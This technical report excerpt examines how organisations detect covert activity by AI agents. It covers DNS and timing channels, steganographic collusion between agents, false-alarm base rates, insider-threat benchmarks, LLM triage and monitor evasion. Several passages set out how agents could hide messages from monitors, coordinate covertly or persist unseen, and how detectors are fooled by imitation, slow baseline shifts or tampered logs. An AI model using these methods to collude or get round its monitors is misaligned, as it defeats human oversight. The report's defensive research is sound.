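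Ruffing, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Identification of Real-world Malware's DNS Covert Channels*, reduced the false positive rate to about 0.2 percent per window of 20 lookups to the same domain. Their method turns each looked-up name into a short digest, designed so that similar names have similar digests, and compares all 190 pairs in the window. Ordinary lookups to one domain tend to follow a pattern, while encoded data makes the names differ. A random forest then classifies the window by the average and spread of the similarities.

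On altered versions of programs from its training data, the classifier detected 1,357 of 1,460 harmful windows (93 percent) and flagged 7 of 2,241 harmless ones. Two versions of one program, RogueRobin, accounted for 95 of the 103 misses, many of them from periods when the program was idle and repeated the same lookup to request work. This is a serious gap for detecting footholds, which may spend most of their time waiting. The harmless lookups all came from one Serbian internet provider, so the false positive rate could be quite different at a company whose agents use many cloud services. Content delivery networks, which serve web pages from machines with generated names, already somewhat resemble tunnels under this method.

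Another approach measures how much information goes to each domain. *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection* (Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai, 2024) describes a method that does this in real time. In tests on datasets with over 250 billion lookups, it detected leaks as slow as 0.7 bytes a second, with a false positive alert rate below 0.4 percent. An earlier offline method, described in *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017), found all the leaks that the researchers had added to a large provider's logs, at a false positive rate of one in 50,000 domains. The added leaks included traffic from a program used to steal 56 million payment card numbers from Home Depot, a US retailer. In their conference slides, Ozery and colleagues count more than 100 papers on lookup tunnels and say that researchers rarely tested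 the methods on large real-world datasets.

### Entropy tests for timing channels

To detect timing channels, Gianvecchio and Wang, in *An Entropy-Based Approach to Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, measure the entropy of the gaps between events, or how unpredictable the gaps are:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

This test divides gap lengths into 65,536 very narrow ranges, and p(x) is the share of gaps that fall in range x. It sets the ranges so that ordinary traffic fills them equally, which gives the highest possible entropy. A channel that changes the mix of gaps lowers the entropy, and the narrow ranges let the test detect small changes.

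A second test also considers order by measuring how unpredictable a gap is when the preceding gaps are known. Long patterns cause a problem here, because one that occurs only once in the sample looks perfectly predictable. The test therefore adds a correction:

corrected entropy = H(next gap | previous gaps) + u × H(single gap)

Here u is the share of patterns that occur only once. The test tries several pattern lengths and takes the lowest result. It sorts gaps into five ranges, so the maximum is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Ordinary web traffic averaged 1.96 bits, since each gap partly predicts the next. One tested channel replays real gaps in an order set by the secret message. Its mix of gaps looks normal, but their order is nearly random, so it averaged 2.22 bits.

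They tested four channels, with 100 samples of 2,000 packets for each. The table gives the detection rates.

| How the channel sends its message | Entropy test | Corrected entropy test |
|---|---|---|
| Sends or withholds a packet in each interval | 100% | 100% |
| Replays real gaps in a chosen order | 2% | 100% |
| Generates gaps from a model of real traffic | 55% | 95% |
| Delays keystrokes by up to 20 milliseconds | 100% | 4% |

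Each test had a false positive rate of about 1 percent per sample, so using both could produce false alarms on up to about 2 percent of samples. The tests also need a lot of data. With 500 packets instead of 2,000, the corrected test found only 27 percent of the samples from the channel that models real traffic. An analyst applying the test to the gaps between an agent's tool calls would need 40 hours to collect 2,000 gaps if the agent makes 50 calls an hour. At one bit per gap, the agent could have sent 250 bytes by then.

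### Graphs of who reads and writes shared stores

Two agents that communicate through a shared store may never connect to each other, so an analyst can use the store's access log to build a graph, with an arrow from agent A to agent B whenever B reads something that A wrote. The analyst removes arrows between agents that have an approved reason to share information and investigates the rest. The 1993 *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline* describes an older method, Richard Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, which lists the operations that can read or change each shared resource. An analyst can use the matrix to find possible channels in a system's design and the graph to see which ones agents have used.

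The log must cover more than successful reads. In the earlier Unix example, the signal was a failed operation, so the analyst could not draw an arrow for it if the log omitted failures.

In a busy cache, agents often read one another's files, so most of these reads don't indicate a side channel. An analyst can look for suspicious pairs of agents by comparing the number of reads with the number expected by chance. Suppose a cache holds 1,000 files, agent A wrote 20 of them, and agent B reads 50. If B's choices had nothing to do with who wrote the files, about one of the 50 would be A's (50 × 20 / 1,000). Twelve would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Those files could still be popular, so the analyst should check how often other agents doing B's kind of work read them.

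*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a general version of this test, which shuffles the agents' identities in the records many times and measures how much the real pattern differs from the shuffled ones. The paper also proposes raising an alarm when an agent has an unusual position in a graph of agents and tools. It does not yet report measurements of either method.

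*Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* describes a system that uses a related graph, which links machines to the outside domains they contact. The system spreads suspicion through the graph, for example from a compromised machine to the domains it contacted. On simulated attacks, about 98 percent of its detections were correct, and it missed about 6 percent of what it should have found. In these tests, the system started with hints, such as one or more machines known to be compromised. An analyst looking for the first sign of trouble has no such starting point, unlike one who already suspects an agent.

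### How much a channel can carry

Suppose an agent can save each result under any of 16 permitted names, and another agent can see which name it chose. Each choice can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits. At 1,000 saves an hour, the names can carry 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, an hour.

At 500 bytes an hour, the channel could carry a note of about 80 words in an hour, or a 512-bit encryption key in less than eight minutes. If the agents had agreed on 16 possible plans beforehand, one agent could use a single operation to tell the other which to follow. But a 10-megabyte customer file would take more than two years. The channel is dangerous because agents can use it to coordinate and to leak small secrets, but it is nearly useless for stealing data in bulk. It is also slower than the leaks that volume-based detectors find. Its rate of 0.14 bytes a second is a fifth of the slowest rate that Ozery and colleagues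 report detecting.

Detecting its use may be impossible. If the agent normally uses all 16 names equally often, the choices in an encrypted message would look just like its usual ones. If it normally uses one name half the time and the others equally often, it can imitate that pattern and still send about 3 bits per choice. Ghanem gives the general limit, which follows from established results in statistics:

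detection rate ≤ false positive rate + √(ε/2)

Here ε is the relative entropy, in nats, between traffic with hidden messages and ordinary traffic, which measures how much the two differ statistically. With ε = 0.005 and a false positive rate of 1 percent, a detector that sees only this traffic can find at most 6 percent of cases of hidden messages.

A defender can limit the channel's capacity without knowing whether anyone uses it. If the harness chooses the names, the agent cannot send anything through them. If the agent needs some choice, allowing two names instead of 16 cuts the capacity to 125 bytes an hour, and also allowing only 100 operations an hour cuts it to 12.5. *Striking Back At Cobalt* (2025), a paper on detecting malware from its traffic, describes a defender who only observes as a "passive warden". A defender who limits capacity must also change the traffic.

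The same approach works for other channels. Ghanem recommends strict formats for tool inputs, removing extra spaces, and converting equivalent inputs to one standard form. Random delays reduce the capacity of timing channels but slow the system down. Text is harder to restrict without losing its purpose, but software can paraphrase each message before delivery. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrasing limited hidden codes to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, an agent that writes 100 kilobytes an hour could send only about 37 bytes of hidden data an hour. But Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which one-bit codes optimised to survive paraphrasing got through more than 90 percent of the time.

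An organisation has to add up the capacity of every channel, including the lengths, timing and order of the agent's actions. As Lampson warned, it may not find all of these channels.

### Why agents are a hard case

Beacon detectors distinguish malware, which keeps to a schedule, from people, whose activity is irregular. An agent doing legitimate work may poll a service every few seconds, send a burst of requests, or pause unpredictably while its model produces an answer. Timing is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent's activity is legitimate.

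*When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) simulated agent traffic over the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. RITA, which scores the regularity of connections from 0 to 1, gave every simulated agent a 0. Suricata, which checks traffic against more than 44,000 rules for known attacks and suspicious patterns, raised no relevant alarms, even on decrypted traffic.

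Sohail concludes that RITA misses agents because their calls are irregular, but the 60-second runs were too short to establish this. RITA also gave a score of 0 to simulated malware with regular call-backs, because those runs produced too few connections to score. The irregular agent profile would average only about 12 calls a minute, so too few connections could also explain its score.

In the experiment, decryption let Sohail's sensors record tool names, database queries, commands and file paths as well as addresses, timing and volume. A hijacked agent that sends data through an approved tool can produce the same pattern of connections as one that hasn't been hijacked, so only the contents would reveal the difference. Suricata's rules didn't cover this kind of content, but a reviewer who knows the agent's task could still notice a patient's name in a web search or a login key in a bug report.

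Reading the contents works less well when the message is hidden in ordinary language. Denamganaï ran 50 simulated markets with AI agents as buyers and sellers. In 20 of them, two sellers shared a code in which a message beginning with S meant the partner should hold its price, and one beginning with L meant it should lower it. A language model that read only the first seller's messages reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets, missing both the code and ten markets in which the seller stated its intention openly. A monitor that read every seller's messages wrongly flagged nine of the ten markets with no collusion.

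Denamganaï's alternative is to test how the partner reacts. Investigators replay the partner's recorded input with the message reworded but its meaning unchanged, and measure how much the partner's choices change. They then repeat this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model without the partner's private instructions or memory. The score is

score = TV(partner) − TV(outsider)

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each action. If rewording makes the partner hold its price in 30 percent of replays instead of 90, and lower it in the rest, TV is 0.6. With the code alone, the average score was 0.59, and it was about 0.5 when the seller also stated an intention. Without the code, it was between −0.10 and −0.01.

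The test separates the markets well, but it needs the partner's full input and a way to run its model again. An organisation with that much access could also have read the code directly, because it was written in the sellers' private instructions. The test would be more useful for a code that a reader might overlook in a long memory file. It would miss a convention that every copy of a model had learned in training, because the outsider would react to it too. Investigators should therefore also try an outsider based on a different model.

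Investigators with access to a model's internal activity can check it for signs of collusion. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites detectors of this kind that identified familiar collusion schemes perfectly but did substantially worse on new ones.

Traffic statistics on agents are still worth collecting because they are easy to gather, work on encrypted connections, and can detect bulk transfers and many lookup tunnels. For approved connections that carry ordinary language, comparing the transcript with the task is the better first check because it can catch information that an agent passes on openly. Neither method reliably detects a message carried by the choice of what to say. An agent with ten true findings can signal to another by choosing which one to report first, and rewording the report would not remove the signal. The organisation can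 reduce such choices by requiring agents to report all their findings in a fixed order, but the agents then lose some of the flexibility that makes ordinary language useful to them.

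## False positive rates and rare events

Most detectors tested on agents flag between 3 and 8 percent of harmless sessions. Whether that rate is acceptable to an organisation depends on how common harmful sessions are. If they are very rare, nearly every alarm is false, even when the detector classifies most sessions correctly.

Take N sessions, of which a share p is harmful, and a detector with detection rate d and false positive rate f. It raises N × p × d correct alarms and N × (1 − p) × f false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is therefore

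precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. Written as odds, it separates what the detector contributes from what was true beforehand:

odds that an alarm is correct = p / (1 − p) × d / f

The odds that a session is harmful are p / (1 − p) before the detector examines it, and an alarm multiplies those odds by d / f.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 agent sessions are harmful, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them with a false positive rate of 1 percent per session. It raises 9 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is correct. An alarm multiplies the odds that a session is harmful by 90, but those odds start at about 1 to 100,000. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could raise only 9 false alarms across the million sessions, a false positive rate of 0.0009 percent. Raising the detection rate to 100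 percent would add only one correct alarm.

A company with 250 agents that each run 40 sessions a day would take 100 days to reach a million sessions. Its staff would get 100 false alarms a day and one correct alarm about every 11 days. At 15 minutes each, the false alarms would take 25 hours of work a day.

The table gives the precision of a detector that catches 90 percent of harmful sessions, for different base rates and false positive rates.

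| Harmful sessions | 5% false positives | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 27% | 65% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 8% | 47% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 47% |

The true base rate for covert persistence by agents is unknown, but test sets probably contain a far higher proportion of harmful cases than real deployments do. In *StepShield*, 8.1 percent of traces are rogue, and at that rate about 60 percent of the alarms from its language model judge would be correct. If one session in 100,000 were harmful, about one in 6,000 of the judge's alarms would be correct.

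### Axelsson's argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the base rate fallacy to computer security. It starts with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. Most people guess a much higher figure because they commit the fallacy of ignoring how rare the disease is.

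He then imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines produce a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Counting every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them harmful. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per event, a detector that catches every intrusion raises two correct alarms and one false one each day. If it catches only 70 percent of intrusions, 58 percent of its alarms are correct. If the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and at best 2 percent of alarms are correct, "by which time", he predicted, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

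The expanded version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares this requirement with published results. Every anomaly detector it covers had a false positive rate at least ten times too high. The best detector that used descriptions of known attacks came close, but Axelsson doubted that it would do as well on real networks, because the harmless traffic in the test may have varied too little.

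The argument rests on assumptions he chose and did not measure. He treated each event separately, although he conceded that someone using a stolen account might affect many events. He also assumed that a person has to respond to every alarm.

He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. This may not hold for agents. The number of outside attackers doesn't depend on how much work a company does, but a model that misbehaves in one session in 100,000 will misbehave more times as it runs more sessions. The base rate and precision then stay the same as the company grows, though the number of false alarms still grows with the number of sessions.

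*The Base Rate Fallacy Revisited*, a blog post, points out that some rules have no false positives by definition. A rule that flags any outside machine contacting many internal ones will always find a scanner, because scanning means contacting many machines. The same is true of a rule that flags every new administrator account. But the analyst needs to know whether the account is unapproved, which the rule doesn't check, so its false positive rate for covert persistence depends on how many approved administrator accounts the company creates.

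### Masqueraders among 50 Unix users

Tests on human insiders show how far detectors are from Axelsson's requirement. In *Computer Intrusion* (2001), Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues recorded the first 15,000 commands from each of about 70 Unix users. They chose 50 users as targets and inserted stretches of the other 20 users' commands into the targets' data to imitate masqueraders. They split each target's commands into 150 blocks of 100, trained six detection methods on the first 50 blocks, which had no insertions, and tested them on the other 100 without knowing where the insertions were.

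In this experiment, a masquerade had a 1 percent chance of starting at each clean block and an 80 percent chance of continuing into the next block. On average, 4 to 5 percent of the tested blocks therefore came from a masquerader. One method, which looks for commands that few people use, had a cut-off that only 1 percent of blocks should exceed during normal use. If a method with that false positive rate detected half of the masquerade blocks, about 70 percent of its alarms would be correct in this experiment. If one block in 100,000 came from a masquerader, 0.05 percent of its alarms would be correct.

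When a false positive rate is measured per block, the number of false alarms per day depends on how quickly commands are entered. Some of the users took months to type 15,000 commands, and others took a few days. An agent that runs 3,000 commands a day produces 30 blocks of 100 commands, so a false positive rate of 1 percent per block means a false alarm about every three days. For 250 such agents, it means 75 false alarms a day.

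The test was hard partly because the masqueraders were ordinary users doing ordinary work. For privacy reasons, the researchers also recorded only the name of each command and not the files it acted on, so copying a login key looked the same as copying a photograph. Command names could still be informative, because almost half of the different commands in the training data had each been typed by only one user. If one of those commands appears under someone else's account, it may point to a masquerader.

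### The CERT datasets

Companies rarely release records of their staff's activity, so most research on insider threats uses artificial data, usually the CERT dataset. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it with the company ExactData and released it in 2013. It simulates about 500 days of logins, web visits, emails, file transfers and removable drive use at a large organisation, and adds a few insiders who each follow one of five scenarios. In one, an insider starts working after hours and uploads data to WikiLeaks. In others, an insider emails files home over three months, or a system administrator steals a supervisor's password. None of the five scenarios involves an insider leaving behind an account or a scheduled job to use later.

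*The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies from 2013 to 2025 that trained a model on the CERT dataset. Nearly half used version 4.2, in which 70 of 1,000 users are insiders, and fewer than a quarter used version 6.2, in which 5 of 4,000 users are insiders.

A detector with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent per user does very differently on the two versions:

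| | Version 4.2 | Version 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders among all users | 70 of 1,000 | 5 of 4,000 |
| Correct alarms (expected) | 63 | 4.5 |
| False alarms (expected) | 46.5 | about 200 |
| Precision | 58% | 2% |
| F1 score | 0.70 | 0.04 |

The detector is equally good in both columns, and its AUROC could be the same in both because AUROC ignores the base rate. According to the review, AUROC and F1 are now the usual measures. AUROC does not reveal the effect of rare events, and an F1 score depends on which version of F1 the researchers chose.

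Jurišić and Tomičić call the result a "performance bubble". They infer it from the share of insiders in each version and did not rerun the same detectors on both, so the size of the effect in published results is uncertain. Detection rates measured on version 6.2 are also imprecise. It has only five insiders, so finding one more or one fewer changes the rate by 20 percentage points. A detector that finds four of the five has a measured rate of 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 28 to 99 percent.

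The review also found that the choice of features affected results more than model complexity did. Well-tuned combinations of decision trees often matched neural networks with much less computation, and detectors that combined data from sessions, days and weeks were better at detecting slow attacks. Several studies adjusted users' scores using the dataset's personality test results, which have no clear counterpart for agents.

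Studies split the data into training and test sets differently and kept different numbers of harmless examples. Discarding harmless examples raises precision directly, so the published figures are hard to compare. Few studies reported how long detection took or how many alarms an analyst would have to read to find an insider. Jurišić and Tomičić want researchers to test each detector on several versions of the dataset and with very few insiders.

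The contents of a test set matter as much as the score, as a result from February 2026 shows. In *Mask-Based Window-Level Insider Threat Detection for Campaign Discovery*, Cain and Beadles (2026) trained an autoencoder to reconstruct separately whether a user did something in a given hour and how much they did. For single days on version 4.2, its precision averaged about 0.71 across cut-offs, and with a strict cut-off it found some attacks without any false alarms.

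But the test included only users who became insiders at some point, which leaves out the other 930. It also included only attacks that lasted between one day and one week, and these came from two scenarios. Cain and Beadles acknowledge that this does not represent a company that doesn't know who its insiders are. The restriction makes sense for testing whether the model detects a change in a user's own behaviour, which was their aim. But it makes the absence of false alarms much less informative, because harmless employees would produce most false alarms in practice. If each of the 930 missing users caused one false alarm a year, there would be about 18 a week.

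### PRODIGAL's trials on a real company

The most realistic tests come from a DARPA programme that obtained monitoring data on about 5,500 employees at an unnamed company. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues tested a system called PRODIGAL on two months of this data (*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, 2013). Monitoring software recorded about 1,000 actions per person per day. A separate red team (experts who play attackers) modelled scenarios on known insider cases and added the resulting activity to real employees' records. The developers saw the answers only after submitting their results.

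The researchers scored user-days, each covering one person's activity on one day. About 0.08 percent of user-days contained inserted activity. September 2012 had 98 such user-days, and for two of the detectors, the table shows how many of the 98 ranked near the top.

| Detector | AUROC | In top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General statistical detector | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
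| Detector for a leader who recruits colleagues to steal data | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

An analyst with time to investigate 500 user-days that month would have found 3 of the 98 harmful ones with the general detector and 43 with the other, even though the general detector has a far better AUROC. An AUROC of 0.970 means that, on average, 3 percent of harmless user-days rank above a harmful one. In a month with roughly 120,000 user-days, that is about 3,600 harmless ones.

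The general detector's top 5,000 user-days contain 73 percent of the harmful ones, with a precision of 1.4 percent and a false positive rate of about 4 percent. The specialised detector's top 50 user-days have a precision of 18 percent and a false positive rate of about 0.03 percent, but they contain only 9 percent of the harmful user-days.

The specialised detector was partly lucky, because its designers did not know what the red team would insert, and the insertions happened to include employees who conspired to steal data and start a rival company. In October, it placed 12 of 44 harmful user-days in its top 500. A detector based on web activity did badly in both months because the inserted insiders rarely used the web. The researchers counted all the real employees' activity as harmless, so if any were stealing data, a correct alarm about them would count as a false one.

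Young, Memory and colleagues, in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (2014), extended the trials to eight months and 13 scenarios. The best detector changed from month to month and couldn't have been known in advance, so the team combined many detectors automatically, without using labels that identified the threats. The combination had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.90, and in every month it reached at least 90 percent of the best single detector's AUROC.

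They also measured how far down the list an analyst would have to read to find the first lead. For the two groups of conspirators in October, the best detector ranked the first harmful user-day 17th and 13th out of about 150,000. In April, the best detector ranked a harmful user-day first. These ranks are impressive, but they come from the detector that turned out to be best. The results also show that finding one sign of an insider can be much easier than finding all of them, and one sign may be enough to start an investigation.

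### What frequent false alarms do to staff

Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that if half of all alarms were false, most operators would lose all faith in the system. He also repeated old advice that burglars should tamper with an alarm system during working hours, because if they trip it, the guards will probably assume it is another false alarm.

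False alarms take up analysts' time, which lowers the detection rate of the whole system. An analyst who spends 15 minutes on each alarm can investigate 32 in an eight-hour day. If 100 arrive and the analyst picks 32 at random, only 29 percent of harmful sessions will be investigated, even if the detector catches 90 percent of them. Many of Goyal and Bates's interviewees handled five to ten alerts a week. At that rate, with 100 alarms a day, about 1 percent of harmful sessions would be investigated.

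An alert budget is therefore a better starting point than a false positive rate. The company in the earlier example runs 10,000 sessions a day. If its staff can investigate ten false alarms a day, the detector needs a false positive rate of at most 0.1 percent per session. The better detectors have a rate about fifty times higher on agent traces.

### Ranking alarms within a budget

The base rate argument assumes that a detector has a fixed cut-off and that staff must investigate every session that scores above it. Staff can instead rank all the sessions by score and investigate from the top until they run out of time, as in the PRODIGAL trials.

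*Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools* (Greitzer and Ferryman, 2013) proposes a way to test a tool's ranking of people when nobody knows who the real threats are. Experts review both highly ranked and randomly chosen people, without knowing which are which, and mark those who deserve a closer look. The enrichment ratio is the share of highly ranked people marked divided by the share of randomly chosen people marked. In the paper's example, the experts mark 24 of 50 highly ranked people and 1 of 50 random ones, a ratio of 24. Greitzer and Ferryman calculate that a tool with a ratio of 10 would let one analyst find as many people who deserve a closer look as ten analysts could without it, saving $2.25 million a year at $250,000 per analyst.

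The ratio is unreliable when cases are rare. Elsewhere, the paper assumes that 0.05 percent of people, or even 0.01 percent, deserve attention. At 0.05 percent, a random group of 50 would contain nobody of interest 97.5 percent of the time, and calculating the ratio would then require dividing by zero. The method also misses any insider the tool ranked low, unless that person happens to be in the random group.

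Ranking helps only if harmful sessions score higher than the harmless ones that also raise alarms. Suppose the company can investigate 1,000 of its 10,009 alarms. If the ranking is no better than chance, staff can expect to find about one of the nine harmful sessions. False alarms with a common cause can also fill the top of the list. When a supplier replaces the model behind the agents, thousands of harmless sessions may look unusual on the same day and push other alarms too far down the list for staff to reach.

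### Requiring several signals to agree

Requiring several detectors to agree is a stricter test than the single one in the base rate argument. If their errors are independent, each alarm multiplies the odds that a session is harmful by that detector's detection rate divided by its false positive rate (d / f). Three independent detectors, each with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, would all flag about 7 of the 10 harmful sessions and about 1 of the 999,990 harmless ones.

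Now suppose that one harmless session in 1,000 is an unusual deployment that sets off all three detectors. Each detector can still have a false positive rate of 1 percent, but together they raise about 1,000 false alarms for the same 7 correct ones. Less than 1 percent of the joint alarms are correct, down from almost 90 percent. Testing each detector separately would not reveal this, so researchers need to report how often detectors are wrong about the same session.

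The PRODIGAL results suggest that such overlap is common. Young and colleagues chose detectors that were as different from one another as possible, yet the combination never had a higher AUROC than the best single detector, and equalled it in only two of the eight months. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar outcome over 16 months, with results within 5 percent of the best detectors. If the detectors' errors had been independent, combining them should often have produced better results. The detectors all used the same monitoring records, so many of them could flag the same employee for an unusual but harmless day.

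A second signal from different records is more promising. A list of unapproved lasting changes comes from inventories and approvals, while an anomaly score comes from activity. In the earlier reconciliation example, ten changes a day remained unmatched. If the company's 100 daily false alarms were unrelated to these changes, only one false alarm every ten days would involve a session with an unmatched change. In the worst case, every unmatched change would come from a session that also raised an alarm, and staff would have ten cases a day to investigate. Correlated errors can remove the benefit of combining the two lists, but the combined list can't be longer than the shorter one. The combination still misses any foothold that the inventories don't cover.

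### Grouping alarms into campaigns

Axelsson judged each event by itself, but an intruder may leave traces in many events. Analysts can group alarms by agent, day or account and investigate any group that contains enough alarms.

In the example of a million sessions, 250 agents working for 100 days produce 25,000 agent-days of 40 sessions each. A harmless agent-day has 0.4 false alarms on average. If errors are independent, only about one of the harmless agent-days will have five or more false alarms. If one agent carries out all ten harmful sessions on the same day, that day will almost certainly have at least five alarms. Staff who investigated every agent-day with five or more alarms would have about two cases in 100 days, one of them real.

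This improvement again depends on false alarms being independent. If they instead came from 250 agent-days of deployment work on which the detector flags all 40 sessions, the false positive rate per session would still be 1 percent, but there would be 250 false groups and only one real group.

The agent may also spread its harmful sessions evenly over the 100 days. They would then add 9 alarms to the 40 false ones an agent would have in that time anyway, too few to stand out. Cain and Beadles found that attacks in the CERT data were concentrated in a few very unusual days, so averaging over a long period would dilute them. Scoring each period only on its most unusual days worked better, with an average precision of up to 0.84, though on the same restricted set of users.

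A foothold may involve just two sessions, one that creates it and another that uses it days later. Grouping alarms by the account, key or scheduled job involved would connect these sessions however far apart they are, but only if the detector flags both. If it detects each session 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will flag both 81 percent of the time.

For each October scenario, at least one of four PRODIGAL detectors ranked one of the participants 30th or 31st among the company's employees for the month. Senator and colleagues expected that an analyst who started with that participant could find the others by looking at whom that person had contacted.

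### Automated triage by language models

Triage is a quick first reading to decide which alarms deserve a full investigation. If a language model does it, human attention no longer limits how many alarms an organisation can examine. If the judge in *StepShield* kept its 95.4 percent detection rate and 5.6 percent false positive rate on the company's 10,009 alarms, it would pass on 8 or 9 of the 9 correct alarms and about 560 of the false ones. Staff would then spend about an hour and a half a day on fewer than six false alarms, but still only 1.5 percent of the alarms they received would be correct.

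The assumption that the judge performs equally well in triage is doubtful. Its false positive rate was measured on a general mix of harmless traces, but the harmless sessions in triage have all been flagged by another detector and are likely to be harder to classify. If the judge forwarded half of them to staff, they would have 50 false alarms a day. Organisations should measure a triage model on harmless alarms from the detector it will work with. They could also have a person review a random sample of the alarms it dismisses, because otherwise nobody will notice when it dismisses a real one.

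The judge and the detector should make fewer of the same errors if the judge sees evidence that the detector didn't use, such as the original request and the list of approved changes for an agent session. Asking a second language model to read the same transcript adds less, since both may misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

### Pausing and replaying the agent

Following up an alarm about an employee is slow and can do harm. Greitzer and Ferryman warn that acting on a mistaken prediction may hurt the employee and expose the employer to a lawsuit. Confronting someone with a list of risk factors could amount to harassment and make a stressful situation worse. Lawyers may prefer to keep watching until there is evidence strong enough for court, while security staff want to act immediately.

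An organisation can pause an agent without any of these problems, which answers the part of the base rate argument about the harm a false alarm does. If an automatic check takes five minutes and releases the session when it finds nothing, 100 false alarms a day briefly delay 100 of 10,000 sessions. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. Waiting for more evidence is much less dangerous while an agent is paused than while it is taking thousands of actions a day.

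Delays add up when agents depend on one another. If a job has 20 sessions that each need the previous one's result, a false positive rate of 1 percent per session will stop 18 percent of harmless jobs at least once. If stopping midway would leave a server half configured, organisations can let the step finish and then withhold the new accounts and keys until the check is complete.

Replaying the flagged session in an isolated environment makes the check more informative. At ten reruns per alarm, 100 alarms a day would add 1,000 sessions, a tenth of the company's normal workload, which is expensive but possible.

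Replays have the same weakness as comparisons between copies of a model. An agent that creates an unneeded account in every rerun may make the account seem necessary, so an automatic check that looks for differences between runs would release the session. The check should instead compare the account with the request. It must also run before anything can use the account, because pausing the agent that created it does not stop another agent from logging in.

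## Evasion and the integrity of the monitor

Most published detection rates come from misbehaviour that took no account of the detector. Evasion occurs when an actor adapts to the detector in a way that makes an alarm less likely. For example, a detector that doesn't measure file contents will miss a login key stored in a file, but this is evasion only if the agent put the key there because it had worked out that nobody reads the file. The log entries may be identical either way, but a test can measure ordinary failures in advance, whereas an adapting agent can make the detector less effective after the test. Adaptation doesn't require a plan. If developers penalised a model in training whenever a monitor raised an alarm, the training could reward hiding misbehaviour as well as avoiding it.

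### Imitation, slow shifts and false records

An agent can imitate normal activity, which keeps its anomaly score low even though the records are accurate. It can also shift the baseline, because a detector that keeps learning may come to accept harmful activity that arrives in small enough steps. Dey, Velay and colleagues (2020) call this "frog-boiling" in *Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning*. Many researchers reserve "evasion" for imitation and call the corruption of training data "poisoning", a distinction that *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) sets out. Both fit the broader definition because the actor adapts to the detector.

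Interfering with the records means deleting them, altering them or preventing the system from writing them. *SoK* (2026), a review of intrusion detection on individual machines, separates this problem from imitation because imitation leaves accurate records, in which a better detector might find the attack. If the records are false or missing, even a flawless analysis can reach the wrong conclusion.

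### How far detection falls

*SoK* concludes that neither learned detectors nor written rules are inherently robust. It cites one study in which imitation defeated every provenance-based detector tested, and another in which small changes to an attack got past many public detection rules.

In *MirGuard*, Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much detection performance fell when they altered the structure of provenance graphs, either in the data being checked or in the training data. They tested three published detectors and their own, MirGuard. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

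| Detector | No alteration | 10% rate, checked data | 50% rate, checked data | 50% rate, training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatrace | 0.954 | 0.910 | 0.756 | 0.761 |
| Magic | 0.997 | 0.921 | 0.745 | 0.815 |
| Flash | 0.978 | 0.921 | 0.828 | 0.753 |
| MirGuard | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.972 | 0.962 |

Magic's fall from 0.997 to 0.745 means that, on average, the share of harmless nodes scoring above a malicious one rises from 0.3 percent to about 25 percent. MirGuard's score falls much less, but it trains on altered graphs that resemble those in the test.

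The exact figures are doubtful. Several F1 scores published alongside them are higher than the matching precision allows, so at least some of the published numbers are wrong. The starting scores are also generous. The labels for the Cadets recording mark 12,846 nodes as malicious, while Bilot and Pasquier's hand count found at most 123 in any recording. Sang and colleagues edited recorded graphs instead of running altered attacks, so they measured how sensitive the detectors are to such changes. They note that large-scale changes are hard to make quietly and tend to leave more traces.

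Some detectors resist imitation better. *ProvAgent* (2026) describes one that learns which behaviour belongs to which identity. It performed steadily on Cadets against a published imitation tool, because harmless behaviour that didn't fit a program's identity made the program look more suspicious. However, the tool was not designed to defeat ProvAgent, so the test did not include an adaptive adversary. *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (2024) reports that imitation had no effect on its rule-based detector and some effect on Flash.

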